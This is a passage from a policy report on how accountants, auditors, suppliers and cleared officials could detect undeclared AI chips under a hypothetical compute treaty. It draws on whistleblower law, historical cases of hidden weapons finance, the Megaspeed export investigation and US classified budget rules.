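A 120-day wait would be too long for a treaty, because managers who knew about the complaint could move or sell the chips in that time. A treaty body could ask internal auditors to report to their own board and to inspectors on the same day, and still pay them a smaller reward than other staff.

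The SEC programme is also limited to breaches of securities law. A false compute declaration might qualify if the company had misled investors about its compliance with the treaty. The SEC would have much less to enforce against a private company or a government laboratory.

### Which AI whistleblower laws cover finance staff

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, protects finance staff less than safety staff. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports a breach of the act. For reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, it protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and an accountant is unlikely to have that job. The protections also apply only to people with employment contracts under California law, which would exclude most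 staff at data centres in other states.

According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, early drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the later changes. SB 53 would therefore probably not protect a supplier's clerk.

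This may matter less for false compute declarations than for other AI risks. SB 53 does not require companies to declare their chips, so a false declaration would not by itself breach it. But if a treaty became US law, California's general labour code would protect employees who reported a violation of it to the government, whatever their job.

Congress may override parts of SB 53. In June, Roll Call reported on a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Stan described a Senate draft that would also override them (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

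The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be more useful to finance staff. The version senators introduced in May 2025 would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law connected with developing or using AI. They would not have to work on safety, so the Act would cover an AI company's accountant and probably a supplier's clerk. Someone who reported a false declaration would be protected only if Congress had made false declarations illegal, or if they could show that the hidden chips created a serious danger. In August 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) was still urging Congress to expand the federal proposals.

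The EU has the broadest protection of the four. Its AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act, and this was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The directive explicitly covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and it also protects job applicants and former staff.

The AI Act requires a limited form of compute declaration. Developers must notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and must record the computing power they used. A cloud provider's billing clerk who saw far more chip-hours than a developer had reported could have evidence of a breach covered by the EU whistleblower directive. But the act does not require a register of chips, so she would have less reason to report idle servers in an undeclared building. A clerk in Taiwan or Texas would also struggle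 to use European employment law against her employer.

In 2025, US Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report violations of chip export rules 10–30% of the resulting fines. This could appeal to a freight clerk or reseller's accountant who knew that servers had gone to China. The reward would not cover reports of chips that a company had bought legally and hidden at home.

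### Confidentiality agreements and secrecy laws

AI companies have used contracts to discourage staff from speaking out. In 2024, according to Sayidali and colleagues, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Later that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

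An accountant who reported a false treaty declaration would have a stronger legal position because she would be reporting a specific offence. US law already limits how far confidentiality agreements can prevent people from reporting offences. SEC rules forbid companies from using these agreements to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law.

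That protection covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but does not mention international organisations. An employee could probably give the US government a goods receipt listing undeclared servers, but her employer might be able to sue her if she sent it to a treaty body. Scher and colleagues' draft would void confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports, but each member state would also have to change its own trade-secret law.

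Secrecy laws are a much greater obstacle because people who break them can go to prison. In China, an employee who gave a foreign inspector purchase records that the government considered state secrets could face serious criminal charges. US law makes it a crime to give classified defence information to people who have no right to receive it, and the EU's whistleblower directive does not override national rules on classified information. American intelligence staff can take classified complaints to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but both are part of the government that would be hiding the chips.

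## Weapons programmes paid for through shell companies and secret funds

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to a small army and navy and banned it from having submarines or military aircraft. German governments paid for forbidden weapons anyway, first through a naval officer's secret fund and later through a company that did little except sign bills. In the 1980s Iraq bought arms technology with loans that an Italian bank's American branch kept off its official books. Finance staff handled the money in all three cases but exposed only the Iraqi loans.

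### The German navy's film company

Captain Walter Lohmann ran the German navy's transport department from 1920, and his superiors also put him in charge of the navy's secret funds. Some of the money came from selling ships that the Treaty of Versailles had required Germany to scrap. In 1923, after France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, the government set up an emergency fund and gave the navy about 10 million gold marks from it, which Lohmann could spend without the usual audit.

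Lohmann spent the money through companies. One tested seaplanes, another developed fast motor boats, and a small Berlin firm linked the navy to an office in the Netherlands where German engineers designed submarines. He also put money into a bank, a bacon business and a film studio, Phoebus, partly in the hope of making a profit.

Phoebus lost money instead. Banks kept lending to it because the German state had promised to repay the loans if Phoebus couldn't. Ministers had approved one of these guarantees, for 3 million marks, and Lohmann issued others on his own authority.

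On August 8, 1927, Kurt Wenkel, a business journalist at the newspaper *Berliner Tageblatt*, revealed that the navy had funded the studio. He had reportedly heard about it from a former Phoebus employee. Most of the early coverage treated the affair as a waste of public money, and the government encouraged this by describing the payments as support for patriotic films. It asked Friedrich Saemisch, the head of the national audit office, to investigate, but kept his findings about the weapons projects secret. The affair ended the careers of Lohmann, the defence minister and the head of the navy, and cost the state roughly 26 million marks.

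The treaty powers did almost nothing. Their naval inspectors had left Germany in 1924 and their army inspectors in January 1927, seven months before Wenkel's article. The Council of the League of Nations could still have ordered an investigation by majority vote, but it never did. The secret programme continued, and a few senior officials now checked its spending.

An accountant at Phoebus could have seen that the studio's lenders were relying on the navy, and a clerk at the finance ministry could have asked why the defence ministry wanted a guarantee for a film company. Neither would have learned anything about submarines from those documents, because the studio and the submarine office had little in common except Lohmann and his fund. Saemisch found the weapons projects because he looked at everything the fund had paid for. A treaty body that receives a tip about one odd payment should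 likewise look at everything else paid for from the same source.

In 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne* described Germany's secret military aviation, including what had become of Lohmann's seaplane company. A court sentenced the author and the editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison for publishing these details.

### The company that accepted 12 billion marks of bills

Hjalmar Schacht, the president of Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, devised a much larger scheme after Hitler came to power. It used a company called Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft ("metallurgical research company"), or MEFO, which did no research. Four industrial firms, including Krupp and Siemens, supplied its capital of no more than 1 million Reichsmarks. One of its two directors came from the defence ministry and the other from the Reichsbank.

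From 1934, MEFO's business was accepting bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date. A company that accepts a bill by signing it has to pay that sum.

1. Krupp wrote a bill ordering MEFO to pay it 10 million Reichsmarks in six months.
2. MEFO accepted the bill. The government guaranteed payment, since MEFO plainly could not afford it.
3. Krupp could keep the bill, which earned about 4% interest a year, or discount it, which meant selling it to a bank for immediate cash.
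4. The bank could also keep the bill or sell it on to the Reichsbank. The Reichsbank could normally buy only trade bills with at least two sound signatures and no more than three months left to run. MEFO's acceptance supplied the second signature.
5. When the bill fell due, MEFO extended it by three months, and it could go on doing so for years.

The Reichsbank bought the bills with newly created money, in effect lending to the government. The law strictly limited such lending, but the bills were formally the debts of a private company. By the time MEFO stopped accepting new bills in spring 1938, it had accepted about 12 billion Reichsmarks' worth, at least 12,000 times its capital. By one common estimate, the bills covered nearly half of Germany's military spending from 1934 through 1936.

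Very few people saw that total. Krupp's accountants knew about Krupp's bills, and each bank knew about the ones it had bought. The government left the bills out of its budget and published debt, and the Reichsbank's public statements did not identify them. A foreign analyst might have noticed that the Reichsbank was buying more trade bills, but could not have told from its statements how many came from arms makers.

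MEFO's own list of the bills it had accepted would have been the best record of the total. Whoever kept that list could have added up a large part of the cost of rearmament without knowing anything about weapons. Using a shell company to hide purchases also puts the evidence of them in one set of books, although the people who set up the company can choose a bookkeeper they trust.

In January 1939 the Reichsbank's directors, who knew the total, warned Hitler privately that his spending threatened the currency through inflation. He dismissed Schacht and several others.

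By then the treaty powers had known for years that Germany was rearming, because Hitler had announced it in March 1935. The League condemned the announcement, but in June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build submarines again. After that, the bills mainly concealed how much rearmament cost.

A government could copy the scheme by having a tiny company order AI chips on credit and guaranteeing its debts. The chip supplier's credit staff could then notice, as Krupp's accountants could, that a customer with almost no capital was placing orders that only a very rich backer could pay for.

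### Unrecorded loans in Atlanta

Banca Nazionale del Lavoro (BNL), a large state-owned Italian bank, had a small branch in Atlanta. Between 1985 and August 1989, the branch's manager, Christopher Drogoul, and his staff lent Iraq between $4 billion and $5 billion and did not record most of this lending in the branch's official books.

Many of the loans paid for American grain and other farm products, and the US government guaranteed part of this lending. In 1988 and 1989 the branch also signed four loan agreements, worth $2.155 billion in total, for industrial projects under the Iraqi ministry that also ran weapons production. US investigators linked some of the money to machine tools and to Iraq's missile and artillery programmes. One of the companies involved was Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker that Iraqi interests had bought in 1987.

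Staff at the branch kept a second set of records, which they called the "grey books". The branch borrowed money from other banks for short periods and lent it to Iraq. It left both the borrowing and the loans out of its official reports, so the official books still balanced. Staff reportedly took the grey books out of the office when auditors were due.

A company could do the same with chips by moving both the servers and the debt that paid for them into a shell company. Its own books would still balance, so an auditor who checked only for that would find nothing wrong.

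Other people could see parts of the scheme. The banks that lent to the Atlanta branch knew what it owed them, so an auditor who had asked them directly about those loans might have found the hidden borrowing. Exporters knew what they had sold to Iraq. Some were paid through letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller who presents the right shipping papers. Those papers describe the goods, so the staff who checked them could see much more than a clerk handling an ordinary transfer.

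In July 1989 two employees went to federal prosecutors in Atlanta, and agents raided the branch on August 4. The scheme had lasted about four years, roughly twice the median duration the ACFE reports for financial statement fraud.

The employees knew that their bank was making loans it did not record, and that was enough to interest a prosecutor even if they knew nothing about missiles. But they were reporting a foreign bank to their own government. Someone who reports their own government to a foreign inspector takes a much greater risk.

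Investigators took far longer to work out what the loans had bought and who had approved them. Prosecutors treated BNL as the victim of its own branch, but a judge in the case suspected that more senior people were involved. Drogoul pleaded guilty to some charges and received a 37-month sentence in 1993.

### Who owned Megaspeed's chips

Company records have also raised doubts about who really owns a large stock of AI chips. Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, rents out computing power from Nvidia hardware. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), US officials opened an investigation in 2024 into whether the company had sent restricted chips to buyers in China. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.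 Megaspeed denies breaking the law.

AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's immediate and sole owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023. The two companies have the same director and company secretary, and their filings list no other officers.

A Straits Times reporter visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 and found an interior design firm. The design firm's co-founder said it had been there for more than four years and he had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed, according to Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. Swiftdata's company secretary holds the same post at the design firm and may simply have used one client's address for another. Filings for Megaspeed's US and Australian affiliates also contain an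 odd address, listing a shop in a small Australian town as the home of their only officer, according to EconoTimes' *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang’s Home Address* (2026).

Megaspeed's assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its liabilities rose from $22.9 million to almost the same amount. Yet its 2024 cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investing activities, which normally include cash paid for equipment. That would buy about three servers at $285,000 each.

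Megaspeed could have leased the hardware or bought it on credit, and neither would count as cash spent on investment in that year. It could also have bought the hardware to resell, and the payments would then be recorded under operating activities. The contracts behind the $3 billion of liabilities should show who was financing the chips and which explanation is right. An accountant at Megaspeed would probably have handled those contracts, but outsiders can only guess which explanation is right. Thairath Online reports that the company has not explained where the money for its purchases came from.

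Liang notes that Megaspeed's auditors gave it unqualified opinions, the most favourable kind. These opinions are weak evidence about the chips either way, because an auditor can approve a company's accounts without establishing who is behind its owner or what its customers do.

Malaysian and Indonesian customs records provide a separate estimate of the hardware. According to Crypto News Navigator, they show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, from its launch in 2023 to November 2025. That is about $33,800 per chip, close to the prices used earlier, so the count and the value are at least consistent. If all the chips were H100s running at full load, they would need about 200 megawatts, but more than half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which uses more power.

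Bloomberg found that the imports included tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia had seen when it checked Megaspeed's data centres, according to a summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that US officials also noticed that the imports did not fit the data-centre capacity Megaspeed had disclosed. This is the chip balance described earlier, with customs records instead of purchase records. It shows that some chips were unaccounted for at the time of the checks, but they could have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit.

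The evidence about the ultimate owners is weaker. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, concluded only that they "may have ties" to China. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) reports that corporate records connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment, but this does not prove that the Chinese state controls the company now. In a letter to the US commerce secretary, Senator Cotton (2025) went much further and called Megaspeed a case of diversion through shell companies.

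The US government has been more careful in public. In November 2026 it put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before supplying them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place.

A few days later, loan documents provided some of the best evidence so far of banned chips in China. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes filings from a Shanghai bank that lent a Chinese company 96 million yuan ($14 million). The borrower offered AI hardware as collateral, and a serial number in the filings identified one item as a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. A second company described a Blackwell server in the same data centre when it borrowed 90 million yuan from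 a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Exporting such chips to China without a US licence has always been illegal.

The data centre has links to Megaspeed and its former managing director, Alice Huang. But Megaspeed was not one of the two borrowers, and the loan documents do not establish who imported the chips.

Megaspeed maintains that inspections by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has also dismissed the diversion claims. But Malaysia denies having cleared the company, according to Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026). Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer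 Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the lawyers start from Nvidia's list of serial numbers and test the machines, the census could establish how many chips there are, but it would not establish who ultimately owns them.

### What each witness sees

An AI company that wanted 1,000 undeclared chips could lend $31 million to a shell company, which would buy them. The deal would look ordinary to each person who handled it.

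| Witness | What she sees | What she would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant at the AI company | A loan or an investment | The shell company's invoices |
| Sales clerk at the supplier | A new customer that pays on time | The name of the customer's real owner |
| Banker | A transfer between two companies | The reason for the payment |
| Landlord's facilities manager | A tenant using about 1.5 megawatts | The name of whoever uses the chips |
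| Bookkeeper at the shell company | The loan, the invoices and the lease | The AI company's compute declaration |

Nobody listed in the table has to lie. The accountant correctly records the loan, and the supplier correctly reports a sale to the shell company. A lawful data-centre vehicle such as Meta's divides the records similarly, so the structure alone is poor evidence of wrongdoing. The shell company's bookkeeper has by far the most complete view, but she may work for an outside firm that keeps books for dozens of small companies and spends an hour a month on this one.

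A shell company also weakens the protections described in the previous section. A bookkeeper at an outside firm might not count as the AI company's employee, and she may not know which country's authorities to approach.

The supplier may be a better source than the table suggests if it has to ask who owns its customers. In the Super Micro case, Super Micro's staff had false papers naming the buyer as the end user, but a shell company's papers could be genuine because it would own the chips.

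### Records that still connect the companies

Guarantees are probably the best evidence, because a shell company with little money can rarely borrow or buy on credit without one. A guarantee names the organisation that will pay if the shell company cannot. The German state guaranteed the debts of both Phoebus and MEFO. A large company's treasury staff normally keep a list of the guarantees it has given, and external auditors ask about them because they can turn into debts. An inspector could ask for the list and find out what each borrower had bought.

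If the parent pays cash in advance, there may be no guarantee, but the parent still has to get the money to the shell company. If the shell company belongs to the same group, the accountants who consolidate the group's accounts should find the loan, but they would not look for it if a friendly outsider owned the shell company. The parent might then record the payment as a deposit for future cloud services or as a consultancy fee, and an auditor would have to ask what the parent received in return.

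Ownership records can fail to show who controls a shell company. A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if someone else's name is on the shares. Many countries require companies to report their beneficial owners to a register, often with an ownership threshold of 25%. Five partners with 20% each could therefore go unreported, although some rules also cover people who control a company in other ways. Someone can also hold shares for another person and not report it. The US Treasury exempted American companies from federal beneficial-ownership reporting in March 2025, so a treaty body could not rely on that system to find the owner of an ordinary Delaware shell company.

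Shared addresses and staff are easier to check but are weaker evidence. A company secretary may serve hundreds of unrelated clients, as the interior designer in Singapore discovered. It can also be hard to tell who runs a company. According to media reports cited by AsiaOne, Alice Huang stopped being Megaspeed's managing director in November 2023, but ChinaTechNews reports that she was its chief executive when officials interviewed her in 2025. These clues are most useful for choosing which companies' loans and guarantees to examine.

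A treaty could make this easier by requiring organisations to declare the chips they finance, guarantee or have a right to use, as well as those they own. The AI company in the example would then have to declare the shell company's 1,000 chips or lie about a loan in its own books. Its accountant could compare the loan with the declaration without finding out who owned the shell company.

This would be much less effective against a government that controlled the shell company, the bank and the register of owners, as Germany's did in the 1930s. Such a government might not need a shell company if it could pay for the chips through a secret line in its budget.

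## Classified budgets and what auditors are cleared to see

The United States is the best-documented case of a government that can hide purchases in its own accounts, because its laws set out much of what officials may conceal and Congress has published some of what went wrong.

### Ways to hide spending in a state's accounts

The simplest way to keep a budget secret is to publish only its total. The United States has two intelligence budgets, and almost everything below their totals is classified. *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2026) gives a request of $81.9 billion for the larger one. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives $50.0 billion for the other, which pays for the armed forces' own intelligence work. (The Department of Defense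 has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

A year earlier the requests were $81.9 billion and $33.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The military request rose by $16.4 billion, or almost half. At $35,600 each, the increase would buy about 460,000 H100s, but the public cannot tell whether any of it is for computing. Congress details what it authorises in a classified schedule that goes to the appropriations committees and the president, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

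Officials can also list money under a misleading budget line. In recent years, nearly a fifth of the US Air Force's published budget has been money that it passes to other organisations and does not control. An analyst who attributed the whole budget to the Air Force would greatly overestimate its spending and underestimate that of the other organisations.

The Defense Department runs some programmes, called unacknowledged special access programmes, whose existence officials are not allowed to admit. For the most sensitive, the defence secretary can waive the usual written report to Congress and inform only the senior members of the defence committees.

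Some US laws exempt national-security spending from normal audit or bookkeeping rules. The CIA's director can account for confidential spending by signing a certificate, without showing auditors any invoices. Securities law requires listed companies to keep accurate books, but exempts those helping a national-security agency under a written directive issued with the president's authority. An agency could in principle use such a directive to let a chip supplier disguise a sale in its books.

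### Published accounts that may be altered

Since 2018, US accounting rules have also let agencies change their published financial statements to protect secrets. The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which sets the rules for federal agencies, issued a standard called SFFAS 56 that October. FASAB's *SFFAS 56* (2020) sets out three kinds of permitted change:

- An agency may alter how it presents information if its overall financial result and its net position, meaning assets minus liabilities, stay the same.
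- It may leave one of its component organisations out of its accounts and include it in another agency's, even if this changes those totals.
- It may make other changes that FASAB allows in separate interpretations, which can also change the totals.

Under the first rule, an agency with $1.25 billion of AI servers could probably list them as buildings. Under the second, it could move the whole office that owns them into another department's financial statements. Outsiders can't tell how far the third rule goes because, according to FASAB's *Classified Activities*, the interpretation is classified and available only to cleared people who need to know it.

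The second rule drew particular criticism in Government Executive's *Accounting Board Sides with Secrecy Hawks on Classified Defense Spending* (2018). Every federal agency prints the same notice that the rules allow changes, whether or not it has made any, so readers of the published accounts cannot tell from the notice which ones have been changed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* (2018) points out that agencies still have to keep accurate accounts for cleared auditors. A treaty inspector would need those accounts, because a mismatch between the published version and the compute declaration could be the result of a lawful alteration, and a match would be very weak evidence that the declaration is true.

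### Who is cleared to look

Several groups of American auditors can see classified spending if they have a security clearance and a need to know about the programme. The Defense Contract Audit Agency has a branch for classified contracts. Its auditors can examine a contractor's invoices and labour records, mainly to check whether the government is paying a fair price.

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside each department and have wider powers to investigate. But the defence secretary can block the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing certain intelligence and operational matters on national-security grounds, and Congress must then be told. Outside accounting firms with cleared staff also audit some intelligence agencies. For example, the Pentagon expects improved audit opinions on the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in February 2027, both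 in classified reports, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026).

The congressional intelligence committees have members and a small staff with security clearances. Their experience with one agency in the 1990s shows that even cleared overseers can miss a great deal.

### A headquarters in the base budget

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and operates America's spy satellites, and its existence was secret until 1992. In the early 1990s it began building a four-tower headquarters of about a million square feet in northern Virginia. The defence contractor Rockwell International signed the land and construction contracts in its own name.

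The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995) describes how the cost of the NRO's headquarters became known. Committee staff began surveying intelligence buildings in November 1993 and turned their full attention to the headquarters the following April. The NRO gave them a chart showing a budget of $347 million. When President Clinton declassified the project on August 8, 1994, the announced price was $310 million.

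John Warner, the committee's vice chairman, said at the hearing that the senators had known about the building but not its full size or cost. Associated Press' *Huge Spy Office Sneaks Up on Senators* (1994), published two days earlier, overstated the secrecy by reporting that the complex had been unknown to its congressional overseers.

Congress had encouraged the NRO to bring its scattered offices together and had approved the initial funding. It had also required prior approval for buying land and buildings. But the NRO never submitted the headquarters as a separate project. It put the cost in its "base" budget, which covers continuing operations and tends to get less scrutiny from overseers than new requests.

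The committee did receive figures, but they came piecemeal and were hard to compare. In May 1992 the NRO said in written answers that a three-building plan would cost $227.4 million over three years, and that adding a fourth building and moving everyone in would cost another $228 million over five years. Those sums included running costs and totaled about $455 million, well above the total that later shocked the senators. At a briefing in November 1992, the NRO gave a cost of $175 per square foot, which implied a total of only $186 million. Anyone who had tried to reconcile the three figures would have had good reason to ask for a full budget.

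The committee had too few people for that work. The NRO had 25 to 30 people preparing its budgets, while the committee relied largely on one staff member who also had other duties. He drove past the building on his commute, but the NRO's project manager said he had cancelled every site visit the NRO tried to arrange for him, about eight in two years.

The NRO may not have known the total either. Senator Howard Metzenbaum said he had been told that the agency had never budgeted separately for the headquarters and struggled to put the figures together when auditors asked for them. Someone looking for a secret AI cluster could run into the same problem if officials paid for the chips, building and power from different accounts.

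People disagreed about whether the NRO had meant to mislead anyone. Glickman (1994), the chairman of the House intelligence committee, defended the agency in *No Intent Found to Deceive Congress on Virginia Facility*. Marty Faga, the NRO's former director, pointed out that Congress had approved the headquarters in 1990 (Washington Technology, 1994). The written answers from May 1992 partly support them, since an agency determined to hide the cost is unlikely to have sent the committee such large figures.

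The Senate responded by capping spending on the complex at $310 million (Congressional Record, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995*, 1994). Legislators also agreed that the intelligence agencies must clearly identify any construction project costing more than $750,000 (Congressional Record, 1994). A treaty could require the same for purchases of AI chips, at least in the classified budget. A $750,000 threshold would cover any purchase of three or more eight-chip H100 servers at $285,000 each.

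### Billions left over

Questions about the headquarters led to the discovery that the NRO had built up a reserve of unspent money, which the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported in September 1995. Congressional staff believed that some of it had paid for the headquarters. Early press reports put the reserve at between $1 billion and $1.7 billion, and a fuller count in 1996 reached about $3.8 billion.

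The NRO had been collecting money for its satellite programmes faster than it spent it. Its overseers had approved each year's request without finding out how much remained from earlier years. The agency combined parts of the Air Force, the CIA and the Navy, and even its own managers had trouble seeing the total because it had three accounting systems, which it later merged. The Spokesman-Review reported that the defence secretary and the head of the CIA dismissed the NRO's director and his deputy in February 1996.

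$3.8 billion would buy about 107,000 H100s at $35,600 each. A secret programme with a reserve of that size could buy a large cluster without requesting new money, so even a cleared overseer who read every budget request might see nothing unusual. She would also need to check unspent balances and the agency's transfers between programmes.

### Nine failed audits at the Pentagon

The quality of the Pentagon's records is a bigger problem than access to them. On November 16, 2026, the Pentagon failed its department-wide audit for the ninth year in a row. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026) reports that 14 of the department's 25 separately audited organisations passed, up from 11, and that they hold 56% of the department's assets. Newsroom America reports that the 56% includes audit opinions due in January and February 2027, so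 some of that progress is still a forecast.

The most detailed account of the weaknesses, *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026) by the department's inspector general (DoW OIG), covers the previous year. It explains that auditors could not give an opinion because the Pentagon lacked enough reliable evidence for its figures. They found 26 serious weaknesses, seven of them in how the Pentagon tracks its $4.7 trillion of assets. Its property systems often lacked the controls to record assets' locations and values correctly. Staff had never entered some assets, including some from the F-35 fighter programme. Another weakness concerned government property held by contractors, who might hold many military AI chips.

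A typing error can also distort an equipment count. Reuters' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* (2026) describes Army staff who typed the letter "O" instead of a zero in vehicle serial numbers. The maintenance system treated each mistake as a new vehicle, so the Army appeared to own more trucks than it did. The same mistake in a list of server serial numbers would make declared chips look undeclared.

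A missing asset record at the Pentagon would therefore be much weaker evidence of deception than one at a well-run company. A thousand H100s would make up less than 0.001% of the department's assets, and officials could plausibly blame almost any mismatch on bad records. The Pentagon might also struggle to submit an accurate declaration even if it were honest.

Physical counts would help more than another review of the accounts. More than 300 contract auditors are already checking Pentagon inventories in warehouses around the world, according to Newsroom America. They could count AI servers too without much new training, but a secret programme's warehouse might not be among the sites they check.

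### What Walter Kreiser found in the minutes

Budget papers can also reveal secrets. Walter Kreiser, an aviation specialist writing under a pseudonym, used them for his article on Germany's secret military aviation, which *Die Weltbühne* published on March 12, 1929. Most of the article was about the aviation industry's finances and management, and Kreiser turned to military flying only near the end.

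Kreiser drew partly on the minutes of the German parliament's budget committee, whose members had questioned officials about aviation spending in February 1928. He described the successor to Lohmann's seaplane company and a unit near Berlin formerly called "Department M". Each had 30 to 40 aircraft, he wrote, and not all of them were always in Germany, which hinted at the secret German flying school in the Soviet Union.

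Kreiser knew enough about aviation to see, without access to the secret accounts, that the spending and the aircraft made little sense for a country with only civil aviation. A chip specialist might spot similar mismatches in a defence ministry's requests for electrical equipment and cooling, if the ministry published that much detail.

In November 1931 the German supreme court tried Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, in secret and convicted them of betraying military secrets. The defence argued that the information was already public, partly through the committee's minutes. Kreiser escaped to France, while Ossietzky spent seven months in prison before an amnesty freed him. He later won the Nobel Peace Prize while a prisoner of the Nazis.

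Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to reopen the case in 1992. It explained that, under the case law of Kreiser's time, an illegal military activity could still be a protected secret. Citizens who objected were supposed to go to the German authorities, not to a foreign government. A treaty that relied on insiders to report violations would have to overturn that rule in each member state's law, because a secret cluster would be both a treaty violation and a state secret.

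Like the newspaper revelations about Phoebus, the article led to no international inspection.

### A secret cluster at a defence ministry

Suppose a defence ministry buys 10,000 H100s for about $356 million and leaves them out of its declaration. The table shows what each person would probably know. The details would depend on the country and on how tightly the ministry restricted access.

| Person | The money | The chips | The declaration |
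|---|---|---|---|
| Programme's budget officer | Yes | Perhaps only a code name | No |
| Contracting officer who signs the order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cleared contract auditor | Yes | Usually | No |
| Equipment manager at the site | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Supplier's sales staff | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not the final site | No |
| Official who compiles the declaration | No | Only the declared ones | Yes |
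| Inspector general | If she asks | If she asks | If she asks |
| Programme director | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The official who compiles the declaration could be honest and still submit a false one. She would ask each part of the ministry for a list of its chips, but the secret programme's staff would be forbidden to tell her that the programme existed. Making her certify the declaration, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires finance chiefs to certify financial reports, would not help, because she would believe it was true.

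The programme director, the minister and a few of their advisers are the people most likely to know all three facts, and also the most likely to have decided to hide the cluster. An inspector general could find out all three, but someone would first have to give her a reason to investigate.

A cleared contract auditor is probably the best potential witness, because she already sees the invoices and often the serial numbers. A version of the lookup service described earlier, run on the state's classified network, would let her check whether a server is on the register without revealing its serial number to anyone outside. If the server was not on the register, she would still risk prison by telling a foreign inspector.

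### Suppliers, utilities and purchasing notices

Secrecy can prevent finance witnesses from exposing a false declaration in several ways. It splits the facts among people who aren't allowed to discuss them, and it lets officials alter the published accounts. The few employees who understand the whole purchase have passed security checks and know the penalty for talking. Staff at the National Reconnaissance Office, for example, kept the agency's existence secret for three decades.

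The opposing argument is that a defence ministry rarely makes its own AI chips or generates all its own power, so it has to buy from companies whose staff mostly lack clearance. Scher and colleagues make a version of this argument about classified programmes. Ten thousand H100s would need about 15 megawatts with cooling, so a utility's planning staff would know about the site unless the ministry had its own generators.

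Large classified computing projects are harder to hide than small ones. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in computing for US government customers, including about 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity across regions that range from unclassified to top secret. That is enough power for more than 850,000 H100s. A company can hardly build on that scale without telling investors, utilities and construction firms, even when the work is secret. But outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how much of the capacity will serve any one agency, and a cluster of a thousand chips would be too small to notice within it.

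The NRO's headquarters also left traces outside the government. Local officials approved the site plan after being told the building was for Rockwell. A restaurant owner half a mile away told The Virginian-Pilot he had guessed it was a government building, because nobody else would put up anything over three storeys there. He had no way of knowing which agency owned it or what it cost. A utility clerk or a bank employee might know just as little about a secret cluster.

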